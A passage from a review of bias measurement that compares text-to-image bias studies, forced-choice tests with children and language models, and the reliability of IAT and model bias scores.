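The same calculation across all 15 items gives an average of 77%, just below the 79% that Lee observed. Lee counted facial hair in 52 images and the model in 49, but they agreed on only 49 of the 100, about what coin tosses would produce. Since facial hair is fairly easy to spot and the totals nearly match, the two lists of scores may have got out of order. Whatever the cause, these figures don't show that the model can score individual images. Lee's percentages don't depend on the model, but they rest on one person's judgement, and Lee plans to use at least two scorers in future work.

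### Association scores for generated images

Counting men and women fails when a picture contains no people, or several. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapts the embedding association test to generated images. Its Text-to-Image Association Test compares pictures from a neutral prompt with pictures from prompts that name a group.

For the science test, the researchers generate neutral pictures from a prompt such as "A photo of a child studying astronomy". They then replace "child" with male words to generate one set of pictures and with female words to generate another. They do the same for the arts. They compute cosine similarities between pictures using CLIP, a model that represents images as embeddings, and score them much as in WEAT. A neutral picture's association is its mean similarity to the male pictures minus its mean similarity to the female ones.

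Suppose the neutral astronomy pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 to the male versions and 0.76 to the female ones, while the neutral arts pictures average 0.78 and 0.77. The associations are 0.04 for astronomy and 0.01 for arts, a gap of 0.03. Dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation gives d, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

Wang and colleagues ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, with ten images per prompt:

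| Targets | Attributes | Gap | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.492 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.528 | 0.118 |
| European American, African American | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.323 | 0.270 |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.025 | −1.237 | 0.019 |
| Straight, gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.113 | 0.003 |
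| Judaism, Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.003 | −0.099 | 0.442 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.019 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Careers, family | Male, female | 0.026 | 0.639 | below 0.001 |

Careers were associated more with men, as the stereotype predicts, but the science result was small and could easily be chance. Skin tone had a strong effect in the opposite direction from the one expected, with dark skin closer to the pleasant pictures.

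The science result is odd, because Wang and colleagues also note that almost all the example pictures for science show boys, although the prompt did not specify a gender. One explanation is that the score, like those of the IAT and WEAT, is relative, so a generator that drew only boys for both subjects could pass the test. The scores also varied a lot from picture to picture. The gap for science was about three-quarters of the gap for careers, but the standard deviation implied by the table was more than twice as large as for careers. The test's failure to find a link between science and men is therefore weak evidence that the generator has none.

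CLIP responds to clothes, colours and backgrounds as well as to gender, and it has its own associations, which tests such as the iEAT can detect in models that represent images. A high score may therefore come partly from CLIP itself. Headcounts are cruder, but readers can check them by looking at the pictures.

### Occupations across model generations

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used headcounts to compare four generations of Stable Diffusion. They chose ten jobs that men have traditionally dominated and ten that women have. For each job and model, they generated 100 images, 20 from each of five gender-neutral wordings, which came to 8,000 images. DeepFace, a program that analyses faces, labelled each one as a man or a woman. The researchers compared the results with US employment figures for 2023:

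| Model | Men, all images | Average distance from 50% men | Average shortfall of women against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

SDXL did worst on every measure, so newer models were not steadily fairer. SD 3 Medium drew fewer men than SD 1.5, the oldest model, and came closer to matching the workforce, but its average distance from an even split was no smaller.

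The split between types of job explains this. Between SDXL and SD 3 Medium, the share of men in traditionally female jobs fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. In traditionally male jobs, the totals imply a fall only from about 96.5% to 95%. The share of men among pilots rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models. SD 3 Medium therefore draws more women, but mostly in jobs that people already associate with women, so its pictures are not clearly less stereotyped overall.

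Gupta and Brown also tested GPT-image-1, a newer OpenAI model, on 20 images for each of five jobs. Based on the figures for each job, 70% of its images showed men, compared with 84% for the four open models on the same jobs. They rightly treat this comparison as exploratory. It used only one prompt wording, and the margin of error for most of the jobs was about 20 points either way.

### Rewritten prompts

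A commercial product may change the researcher's prompt before it reaches the image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 images for each of 30 professions with four models. Stable Cascade drew men in 100% of its images of surgeons, SDXL in 98% and Meta's Emu in 82%. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew women in 82% of its images of surgeons, and it drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 professions.

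This happened because the system rewrote the prompt before generating a picture, as the replies from OpenAI's developer interface showed. "A Doctor" became a long description of someone "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender", with a white coat and a stethoscope. When Hammad and Sowah asked the system not to modify their prompt, it still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

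These pictures are weak evidence of what DALL-E 3 associates with doctors, because the text it received already specified the doctor's sex. Any association would be in the system that wrote the text. Researchers can separate the effects of the two systems by saving the rewritten prompts and counting how many specify a sex. They can also use open models, as Gupta and Brown did, and run them on their own computers without a rewriting step.

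Products can add information about the user too. When Hammad and Sowah used WhatsApp with a Pakistani phone number to ask Emu for pictures of a politician, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. As with the chatbots that preferred their own names, these results reflect both the model and the instructions it was given. They are still useful for studying what users see.

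### Errors in counting men and women

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, hand-labelled 6,000 images from three open models (SDXL, SD 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0). On average, 64% showed a man and 24% a woman. The labellers could not assign a sex to the other 12% or so, which had no person, several people or no clear face.

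The researchers then ran seven automatic detectors on the same images. They scored each model's bias by taking the difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, dividing by the total, and averaging over 100 prompts. By the human labels, Dreamlike was the least biased model, with a score of 0.631. One detector's labels gave it 0.801, an overestimate of 27%, which moved it to second place. That detector had discarded 81% of the usable images because its confidence scores for them were too low. The scores from FairFace, which first checks for a face, were within 6% of the human-label scores for every model.

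This score should also be compared with about 0.18, the average for an unbiased generator, rather than with zero. With 20 images per prompt, such a generator would rarely produce exactly ten men and ten women. Lyu and colleagues report scores far above 0.18, so their main finding stands, but the same formula could make a nearly fair model look biased.

All seven detectors were also less accurate on women than on men. One of the better ones, MiVOLO, labelled 98.8% of the men correctly and 81.4% of the women. Given 500 men and 500 women, it would label about 587 people as men (494 men and 93 women), or 59% of the total.

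An error of this kind would affect one of Gupta and Brown's most striking results, that 57.6% of the people in traditionally female jobs were men. Their program, DeepFace, was not among the seven detectors, and it matched one author's labels on 48 of 50 images. But a random sample of 50 would contain only about a dozen women, too few to show how often it mistakes women for men. They had also switched off its requirement to find a face, so it would have labelled even unclear images. These problems don't undermine the results for programmers or firefighters, where nearly all the images showed men.

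### The effect of wording

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, avoided automatic labels. They coded the images by hand, and a second coder agreed on every image in a 20% sample. They asked three generators for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person, with 64 images for each combination. The table gives the percentage of women:

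| Generator | Person | Warm person | Competent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| SDXL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |
| All three | 73% | 71% | 23% |

The researchers had predicted that a plain "person" would usually be drawn as a man, but it was usually drawn as a woman. They suggest that developers' attempts to reduce bias may have overcorrected. SDXL, which drew the highest share of men in Gupta and Brown's study of jobs, drew women in 56 of 64 portraits of a person. It drew no women when the word "competent" was added to the prompt, so a single figure for the model's gender bias could not describe both results.

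Gupta and Brown also measured the effect of wording, using the standard deviation of the share of men across their five wordings. It rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium, and was higher for traditionally female jobs. Much of this may be noise. With 20 images per wording, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job with 60% men but only about 4 for a job with 97%, so jobs with a more even split will look more sensitive to wording even if wording has no effect. Weinmann and colleagues' result is too large to be explained by chance.

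### The choice of baseline

When Gupta and Brown had GPT-image-1 draw 20 programmers, four were women. Women hold 22% of US programming jobs, and four is the closest whole number to 22% of 20, which is 4.4. The result does look biased when compared with an even split, because a generator with no preference would draw about ten women, and would draw four or fewer less than 1% of the time.

The reverse also happens. SD 3 Medium drew women in 55% of its images of social workers, which is within the margin of error of an even split, although women make up 82% of US social workers.

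Researchers disagree about whether to compare generated pictures with an even split or with workforce figures. Weinmann and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues treat an even split as the fair outcome, while Gupta and Brown report both comparisons. Hammad and Sowah test against an even split but question whether it is the right standard, since 73% of DALL-E 3's pilots were women, compared with 5.8% of real pilots in one survey. An even split is a goal for how pictures should look, while workforce figures are a check on accuracy. Neither comparison shows whether the model has an association, because a generator that matched the workforce exactly would still link programming with men.

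Comparing pictures with workforce figures also requires deciding which occupation the pictures show. Men make up 52% of US workers in the life, physical and social sciences, but about 80% of physicists and 25% of psychologists. Lee counted 81% men among Midjourney's scientists, which is far above the share for the whole group but almost the same as the share for physicists. "Cleaner" is as ambiguous, because women make up about 29% of US janitors and 89% of housekeepers.

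Comparing two prompts in the same model is often a better way to detect an association, as in the study of children's scientists, vets and teachers. SDXL's change from 88% women to none shows that the model links competence with men, without any comparison to an outside figure. The same approach works for studying how a generator portrays people when the prompt specifies their sex. Weinmann and colleagues found that women smiled more broadly than men in the two generators that produced smiling portraits. Women also tilted their heads further, by an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men, although Midjourney showed no clear difference.

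## The view that forced choice uncovers what open answers miss

A child needs some control of a crayon to draw a scientist and needs words to explain a preference, but pointing takes little of either. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) cites research in which infants of six to nine months, who could not yet talk, looked towards an object when someone named it. Psychologists use "task demands" to mean difficulties unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure, such as finding words or remembering instructions. A four-year-old who says nothing about two groups of people may have no association, or may have one and be unable to describe it. In the second case, a forced choice gives the child a way to answer.

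### Dolls and pictures

The best-known forced-choice studies of children are by the American psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Phipps Clark. In their doll study, published in 1947, they tested 253 Black children aged three to seven. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Psychologist’s Work on Race Identity Helped Overturn School Segregation*, 134 of them attended segregated nursery schools in Arkansas and 119 attended integrated schools in Massachusetts. Each child saw four dolls that differed only in colouring. Two were white with yellow hair and two were brown with black hair. According to *Our Proud Heritage. Understanding Children’s Sense of Identity*, from the early childhood educators' association NAEYC, the Clarks' requests included handing over the doll the child liked to play with, the "nice" doll and the doll that "looks bad".

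According to the website Peaceful Science, 67% of the children preferred to play with a white doll. A brown doll looked bad to 59% and a white doll to 17%. The other 24% chose neither, so the choice was not completely forced. The Clarks concluded that segregation and prejudice made Black children feel inferior, and the US Supreme Court cited one of Kenneth Clark's papers when it outlawed school segregation in 1954. The choices are good evidence that the children had learned which colour people around them valued, but weaker evidence of how the children felt about themselves, since none of the requests was directly about that.

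Later studies found that the choices vary with circumstances. Education Week (1987) describes one in which only 32% of Black children chose white dolls after an intervention. Another study tested 144 children in Trinidad, where very few people are White, and up to 75% preferred the white dolls, so living among a White majority can't be the whole explanation. In 2010 Margaret Beale Spencer tested 133 Black and White children in New York and Georgia. NAEYC reports that the White children often linked their own skin colour with good qualities and darker skin with bad ones, while the Black children leaned towards white much less.

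John Williams, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, turned picture choice into a standard test for children who cannot yet read. In *Preschool Racial Attitude Measure II (PRAM II)*, Williams (1971) explains how to give and score the revised version. The tester shows the child two figures with different skin colours, says that one of them is, for example, kind or mean, and asks which one. A child who keeps choosing the light-skinned figure for good words and the dark-skinned one for bad words gets a high score for bias.

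### Choosing both groups or neither

A child may pick the White figure as the kind one but think the Black figure is just as kind, and the forced-choice format cannot record this. The Clarks asked about "nice" and "bad" separately, which helps a little, but each request still made the child choose one colour over the other.

Doyle and Aboud (1995), in *A Longitudinal Study of White Children's Racial Prejudice as a Social-Cognitive Development*, tested the same 47 White children at ages six and nine. They used the PRAM II and a measure that let children give a trait to more than one group or to none. At nine, the children were less prejudiced. They still gave White people as many good traits and Black people as many bad traits as before, but they now gave more good traits to Black people and more bad traits to White people.

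A forced choice would have hidden this. Suppose a six-year-old thinks ten good words fit White children and two of them also fit Black children. At nine, the child still thinks all ten fit White children but now thinks eight also fit Black children. If the child picks at random whenever a word fits both, the White figure gets an average of 8 + 1 = 9 words at six and 2 + 4 = 6 at nine. The child appears to think less of White children, although that opinion has not changed.

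Other tests separate liking one group from disliking another. Association for Psychological Science's *Kids Come to Like Their Own Before They Dislike "Outsiders"* describes an experiment that put 81 children aged six or eight into a "green" or a "yellow" group. The children could give good items, such as a cookie, and bad items, such as mouldy toast, to a puppet from either group or put them in a neutral box. Children of both ages gave most of the good items to their own group. As the title indicates, dislike of the other group came later. Without the neutral box, the younger children would have had to give the bad items to one of the two groups.

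Ratings can also make the bias look smaller. *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments* (2025) had 643 children rate other children instead of choosing between them. On average, they rated their own racial group 0.12 points higher, about an eighth of a standard deviation. No minority group significantly preferred White children to its own. The change of format could explain the contrast with the Clarks' study, but the decades between the two studies could explain it equally well.

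Still, people face some forced choices in real life. In *Developmental origins of anti-Black bias in White children in the United States* (2022), White children saw photographs of four possible playmates and said whom they most wanted to play with. They chose the White child 39% of the time and the Black child 18%, where chance would give 25%. This does not show that they disliked the Black child, but a child who is rarely chosen is left out whether or not the others dislike them.

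### Questions with a right answer

Hu and Frank applied the idea of task demands to language models. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One set of questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? Many people say $3, but the right answer is $1.50. In the production test, the model had to write the answer. In the forced-choice test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "$1.50" and "$3". A second set used puzzles about patterns of digits.

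The researchers measured the gap between the two formats in log odds, where F is the share of right answers under forced choice and P the share in production:

gap = ln(F ÷ (1 − F)) − ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

A model that scores 80% under forced choice and 50% in production has a gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. The gap tended to be larger in smaller models, as it is in younger children. This pattern was statistically clear for the digit puzzles (p = 0.009) but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training, and its forced-choice score on the digit puzzles rose earlier than its production score.

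Some of the gap may come from guessing. With two options, a model that knows nothing gets half the answers right, but it will almost never write "$1.50" by luck. The gap alone therefore cannot show how much hidden knowledge a small model has.

Hu and Frank also found that results depend on how the forced choice is posed. When they asked models to answer "1" or "2" to show which of two sentences was more grammatical, the models generally did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Most tests of bias in chatbots ask for a letter or number, so they use the more demanding version.

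These results are now mainly of historical interest. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to follow instructions. Since the gap shrank as models grew, it may well be small in today's best ones. Even at the time, West and colleagues found the opposite, that models produced good answers more reliably than they recognised them. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that study were deliberately hard to reject.

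The argument for forced choice also depends on the question having a right answer. The coat does cost $1.50, so a model that consistently prefers that answer has some grasp of the problem, even if it cannot write the solution. But there is no right answer to whether Mary or James should teach maths when the prompt gives only their names. A model that would otherwise call them equally suitable has to name one, and the tester then records a preference that the question may have created.

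### Controlling for order and labels

A forced choice can also measure a model's habit of picking a particular letter or position. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, controlled for this in a test of six open models that can read images. They generated 500 faces and changed one feature at a time, such as the hair or clothes. For each picture, the model had to choose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" and "poor". They told the model there was no correct or preferred answer but still required it to answer (a) or (b).

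The researchers used four arrangements for each pair. The table shows what two models with no opinion about the person would choose:

| Options as listed | A model that always picks (a) | A model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|
| (a) wealthy, (b) poor | wealthy | wealthy |
| (b) poor, (a) wealthy | wealthy | poor |
| (a) poor, (b) wealthy | poor | poor |
| (b) wealthy, (a) poor | poor | wealthy |

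A tester who used only the first arrangement would conclude that both models associate everyone with wealth. Reversing the list while keeping each letter attached to its word, as in the second row, reveals a tendency to pick the first option but not a tendency to pick (a). Across all four arrangements, each model chooses "wealthy" half the time.

Kolli and colleagues ran each arrangement with three random seeds, the starting numbers for the software's random draws. This gave 12 answers for each picture and pair of descriptions, or about 4.7 million per model. The score is the share of valid answers that chose the favourable word, and the effect of a feature is the change in that score:

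shift = score for the edited picture − score for the original picture

If a model picks "wealthy" in 6 of 12 answers for the original face and 9 of 12 after a change of clothes, the shift is 0.25. Subtracting the first rate from the second removes the effect of any general tendency to pick "wealthy".

Clothes had the largest effects. Worn or distressed clothing typically moved the score by 0.167 and formal business wear by 0.121, though the clothing pictures showed the whole body while the originals showed only the head and shoulders. Averaged over all the changes, the shift was 0.244 for "stylish" and 0.114 for "wealthy", but close to zero for "honest" and "loyal". The result for "stylish" is hardly evidence of a hidden prejudice, since the word describes clothes, but inferring wealth from clothes is closer to a stereotype.

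Balancing the order of the options makes a score of 0.5 ambiguous, because the model may have no preference or may always pick (a). A model that always picks (a) will show no shift whatever the person wears. On average, about two-thirds of the shifts were zero. The share of answers that changed when the options swapped places would help to show how many of these zeros came from picking by position.

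StylisticBias uses pictures and forced answers, as the doll studies did, but each question is about only one person. No study seems to have directly given a model the Clarks' requests or the preschool picture test.

### Judging groups singly or side by side

Bai and colleagues found more bias in GPT-4 when it compared two people than when it judged one. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on 19 open models. They rewrote existing bias benchmarks so that each question came in two forms. In the isolated form, a model might say yes or no to hiring Mary as a maths teacher, and separately to hiring James. In the comparative form, it had to choose between them. They presented the options in both orders and ran each prompt 25 times.

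They measured the lean with a parity gap, which runs from −1 to 1:

parity gap = average of (probability of favouring one group − probability of favouring the other)

If a model's answer is yes for James 62% of the time and for Mary 60%, the isolated gap is 0.02. If it picks James over Mary 80% of the time, the comparative gap is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60.

The table gives the size of the gender gap, whatever its direction, for Llama 3.1 70B, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

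| Benchmark | Isolated, with reasoning | Comparative, with reasoning | Isolated, without reasoning | Comparative, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotyped sentences) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| RedditBias (stereotyped sentences) | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BBQ (questions without enough information) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who gets an advantage) | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
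| DecodingTrust (who wrote a toxic sentence) | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

With reasoning, comparison increased the gap on every benchmark, and the other models mostly showed the same pattern. The gap sometimes went against men. On DiscrimEvalGen, the models favoured women when assigning the advantage, and on DecodingTrust they blamed men for the toxic sentences. When the prompt contained enough information to work out the answer, the two forms gave similar results. That fits the distinction between knowledge and preference, because a model that can work out the right answer has less need to rely on the group.

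Marcuzzi and colleagues describe comparison as a catalyst for latent discrimination. A simpler explanation is that choosing between two candidates, such as Ben and Julia, magnifies a slight preference that saying yes to both would hide. Jeong, Park and colleagues found a similar effect without social groups in *The Comparative Trap*. Models that graded texts favoured long-windedness and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two texts than when they scored each alone.

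Some of the benchmarks also come close to testing factual knowledge. On the two sets of stereotyped sentences, models chose the sentence that broke the stereotype as the more unusual one. That choice may reflect how uncommon the association is rather than a preference for the stereotype. DiscrimEvalGen is a cleaner test of preference because its questions are about who should benefit. Its comparative gap was 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B but 0.10 or less for four of the ten main models, including the recent Qwen3.6.

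The researchers then added the option "Prefer not to answer". On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time, and the gap among its other answers fell from 0.77 to 0.33. Averaged over all its replies, the gap was therefore about 0.03 (0.08 × 0.33). Marcuzzi and colleagues call the option's effect marginal because the remaining answers are still skewed. That is true for the stereotyped sentences, where every model still chose a sentence more than half the time and the gap among those answers hardly shrank or even grew. But on BBQ, the gap among the remaining answers shrank by more than five percentage points in nine of the ten models. In these cases, most of the measured preference existed only because the model had to pick someone.

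They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes comparative bias worse. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b had gaps of 0.65 and 0.77 on the stereotyped sentences. Without it, the model's gaps were within 0.03 of zero on all five benchmarks. But a model that always picks option A also gets a gap of zero when the researchers average over both orders. Reasoning may therefore have led some models to choose based on the people instead of the option letters, which would reveal a preference without creating or strengthening it. If small models rely more on position, this could also explain why larger models had larger gaps on several benchmarks.

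Marcuzzi and colleagues checked for such habits in replies that were presented as random. Most of these replies favoured the same group in both orders, though a few models mostly chose by position. When they explicitly asked for a random answer, Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 0.72 on DiscrimEvalGen, but Qwen3.6 was within about 0.05 of zero on four of the five benchmarks.

The results from Marcuzzi and colleagues also weaken the case for indirect tests. Bai and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did well on direct benchmarks, but those benchmarks either had the model judge people one at a time or let it decline to answer. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked direct questions that required a comparison, they found large gaps. Disguising a test's purpose may therefore matter less than preventing the model from treating both groups alike.

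### Free answers to inkblots and abstract art

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) gave people and models no options to choose from. They used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which they chose because no group has an established way of interpreting them. 300 people each looked at four images and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind for each image. Another 1,500 people then predicted how members of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or men and women, would answer.

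GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks. For the first, the prompt gave the model an identity, such as "You are a Republican". The researchers ran each prompt 80 times, at four settings for randomness. They then asked a model to guess from each list of words which group it belonged to. If the groups answer alike, the guesses will be right about half the time. With GPT-4o mini as the guesser, the percentages of correct guesses were:

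| Who answered | Politics, own answers | Politics, predictions | Gender, own answers | Gender, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% | 54% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% | 51% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 79% | 60% | 90% |

People's own answers hardly depended on their group, but their predictions exaggerated the differences between groups, and the models' predictions exaggerated them more. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination, because the predicted differences matched neither the human answers nor the models' own first answers. The pattern was similar when Llama did the guessing.

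The models' answers were also less varied than people's. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are harder to predict. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and two bits when four answers are equally common. Giving GPT-4o mini a person's answers to three images before asking about a fourth made its answers more varied, but still less varied than people's. The abstract calls this fine-tuning, but the researchers only added the answers to the prompt, without retraining the model.

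The models' stereotypes were much clearer when they had to describe two groups, but this supports the case against open questions less than it first appears to. The prediction task falsely told participants that research had found significant differences between the groups, and the models received the same prompts. A respondent who believes this has good reason to write two contrasting lists. Like a forced choice, the task discourages respondents from answering that the groups see much the same things. The results show which stereotypes the models can produce on request, but not that those stereotypes shape the models' own interpretations.

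Open answers can reveal stereotypes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories that 23 leading models wrote in ten languages. They found harmful associations that changed with the language of the prompt and often targeted groups prominent where people speak that language. They also report that recent models have largely mastered the well-known bias tests, most of which ask a model to recognise a stereotype or complete a set sentence. The stories revealed stereotypes in these models that the more restricted tests had missed.

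## Whether the scores are reliable, and what they describe

People who take the IAT twice often get noticeably different scores. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Lai put the test's average internal consistency at 0.80 and its average test–retest correlation at 0.50. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) note that scores on implicit measures generally are often adequately consistent within a session but unstable over time.

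The two averages roughly divide the variance in people's scores into three parts. About half carries over from one session to the next, about 20% is noise from trial to trial, and the other 30% is consistent within a session but gone by the next one. That 30% might reflect mood, a recent conversation or the order of the blocks.

In a 2007 talk to the Association for Psychological Science (APS), described in APS's *The IAT*, Greenwald called the retest reliability acceptable for research but not for diagnosing a single person. His remedy was repetition. Early studies put the retest reliability of the Brief IAT, a shorter version, at around 0.50, and he expected four repetitions to raise it to about 0.80. The standard formula for averaging n tests, each with reliability r, gives the same answer:

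reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 4 and r = 0.50, that is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.80.

### The precision of one person's score

To work out how far off one person's score may be, psychologists use the standard error of measurement:

SEm = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. With an SD of 0.40 and a retest reliability of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.28. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.55, on either side of a score, so a person with a D score of 0.40 has an interval from about −0.15 to 0.95. Project Implicit used to label this score a moderate bias in its feedback, but the interval runs from a weak bias in the opposite direction to a strong bias in the same direction.

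This formula gives everyone's score the same precision, although some people respond more steadily than others. Cummins and Hussey therefore calculated a separate interval for each person. They used data from more than 20,000 visitors to the Project Implicit website, who had taken various combinations of six implicit measures on race, politics or self-esteem. For each person, they drew 2,000 random samples from that person's trials, rescored the test each time, and used the spread of the resulting scores to calculate the interval.

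The researchers then counted how many people's intervals excluded a score of no effect, and how often they could tell two people's scores apart. The IAT did best on both counts. The table shows how far the other measures fell short of it, in percentage points:

| Measure | What people do | People distinguished from no effect | Pairs of people distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief IAT | Take a shortened IAT | 12 fewer | 14 fewer |
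| Single-Target IAT | Take an IAT with one group instead of two | 30 fewer | 19 fewer |
| Affect Misattribution Procedure | Judge an unfamiliar symbol just after seeing a picture | 49 fewer | 30 fewer |
| Go/No-Go Association Task | Respond to some items and hold back on others | 57 fewer | 43 fewer |
| Evaluative Priming Task | Judge words just after seeing a picture or another word | 58 fewer | 42 fewer |

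The IAT distinguished at least 58% of people from no effect, while the priming task distinguished at most about 42%. IAT scores were more spread out, so more of them were clearly different from zero, even though their intervals were typically slightly wider than the priming task's.

Cummins and Hussey also calculated intervals for the race IAT at the old feedback cut-offs. A D score of 0.15, once labelled a weak bias, had an interval from −0.21 to 0.51. The interval for 0.35, the cut-off for a moderate bias, was 0.02 to 0.68. They conclude that a score must reach about 0.35 before it reliably shows that a person has any bias.

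Their intervals are narrower than the ±0.55 calculated above because they include only the noise within one session. Putting the internal consistency of 0.80 into the standard error formula gives ±0.35, close to their figures. An IAT score is therefore a fairly good measure of how someone responded that day, but a much poorer measure of how they usually respond.

### People or situations

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, argue that the tests describe situations better than people. Individual scores fluctuate, but the averages for whole regions are stable and correlate with racial disparities in those regions. On this account, a score reflects how easily a stereotype comes to mind at that moment, which depends mostly on a person's surroundings. A region's average can therefore stay stable while its residents' scores vary. This view fits an example Greenwald gave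 in his talk, that a friendly conversation with a Black experimenter just before the test temporarily reduces the measured bias.

Connor and Evers (2020) reply in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that averaging alone would make group scores stable. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.40 for individual scores but only 0.03 for the true averages of counties. If researchers test 1,000 people in each county, the variance due to chance in a county's average is 0.16 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00016. The variance of the true averages is 0.0009. The reliability of the county scores is therefore 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00016), or 0.85, even if each resident has a lasting attitude that the test measures badly.

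The reply shows that stable averages do not favor either account, since both predict them, but it does not show that surroundings are unimportant. The retest correlation does not settle that question either, because most people live in the same place when they take both tests. A better study would follow people who move and check whether their scores drift towards the average for their new area.

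### What a retest means for a model

Researchers can separate the effects of the subject and the situation on a score much more easily when the subject is a model than when it is a person. An open model's parameters do not change between prompts, so any underlying attitude stays the same. If two scores from the same model differ, the difference must come from the prompt, the settings, the software or the random draws.

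It is less clear what corresponds to a person in these tests. Most researchers treat each model as one individual, while some create a population by giving the same model many different personas. Lehr and colleagues reversed GPT-4o's preference with one line about its identity, which suggests that the subject was the model together with its instructions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that models from one family are not independent, because they share training data and methods. A sample that includes several models from one family therefore has fewer independent subjects than models.

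*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) treats the target words as items and the different scoring formulas as raters. WEAT gives the same score every time for a fixed set of embeddings, so to test its reliability, researchers have to change the word lists or train the embeddings again, either from a different random starting point or on a different sample of text. Few people could afford to retrain a large chatbot, so researchers usually retest a prompted model by sending the same prompt twice.

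### Why repeating a prompt is not enough

Repeating a test is easy, but it removes only the noise from random sampling. Suppose a model averages 0.9 on the word test with one wording, 0.5 with a second and 0.1 with a third. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the three averages is 0.4, so the standard error of the mean is 0.4 ÷ √3, or about 0.23. Running each wording a million times would not reduce this standard error, because it comes from having tried only three wordings.

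With three wordings, the correct 95% interval for the average over all similar wordings is about ±1, which covers most of the scale. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 64 wordings. Treating 150 replies, 50 for each wording, as independent would make the standard error appear to be about 0.03.

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, extends this reasoning to comparisons between models. It divides the variance in scores into parts due to the model, the wording and so on. In a simple case, the reliability of a ranking of models is:

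reliability = M ÷ (M + W ÷ w + E ÷ (w × n))

Scores vary because models differ, because wordings affect models differently, and because of sampling noise. If these three sources contribute equal variance, running one wording 50 times gives a reliability of just under 0.50. Running ten wordings once each gives 0.83 with a fifth of the prompts.

Data from models show the same effect. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repetitions from 1 to 20 raised such a coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that, for models that grade text, repeating a fixed prompt measures noise in the sampling software but doesn't test the effect of the instruction's wording.

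Researchers often try to remove sampling noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero, but this doesn't always work. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies.

### How much the wording matters

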